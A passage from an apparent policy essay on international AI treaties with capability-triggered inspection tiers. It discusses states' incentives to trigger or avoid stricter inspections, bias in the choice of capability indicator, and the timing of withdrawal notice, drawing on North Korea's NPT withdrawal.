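Some parties will want the step to come early. In the bargaining example, tier 2 reduced one state's payoff by 2 and raised its rival's by 6, so the rival would give up as much as 6 to trigger it. It might tune a model to the agreed test until the score passed *L*, or it might refuse to hand over data so that the panel presumes a crossing.

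A state or developer could also press for an indicator that puts its rival closer to the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) per word than OpenAI's. Perplexity per token is therefore lower for Anthropic's models, and a naive comparison would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees quickly answered that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference isn't hard. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the measure for this reason, but two states would check each other's proposals for such an advantage.

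A model tuned to one test would score much better on it than on similar private tests, so the panel should use both. The states would have to maintain a supply of unpublished tests and replace them as they leak. To stop a state from exploiting the presumption, the treaty could tighten inspections only in the state that withheld data, until it supplied the data. That would make the step look more like a punishment, which a capability trigger was supposed to avoid.

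This incentive seems less dangerous than the incentive to conceal, because it does harm only when a state falsely reports a model above *L*. A state that really has such a model should report it, whatever its motive, and must then accept tier 2 inspections at its own sites.

### Leaving just before a step

A state that cannot stop tier 2 may withdraw before that tier begins. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the required three-month period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that only one day of that period remained. Other members disputed this, but inspectors had already left the country.

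In the running example, tier 2 begins twelve months after a model crosses *L*, and a developer may see the crossing coming three months ahead. With six months' notice, its government could leave nine months before the stricter inspections. With eighteen months' notice, it would still be a party when they began and would face one full round:

| Notice period | Month of exit, if notice comes three months before the crossing | Time under tier 2 |
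|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | None |
| 12 months | 9 | None |
| 18 months | 15 | 3 months |

The treaty could also treat a notice of withdrawal as a trigger, so that preparation for tier 2 begins at once. The rival would at least learn sooner that something was wrong. That warning may be more useful than the extra inspections, which a withdrawing government might refuse.

A long notice period burdens an honest state. If the capability indicator doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in eighteen months, and a state with good reason to leave would be bound that whole time. It would want a faster exit when its rival commits a serious breach. But a state that only wanted to avoid tier 2 could use that exit by alleging a breach, so the panel would have to confirm the breach first, and its vote could tie again.
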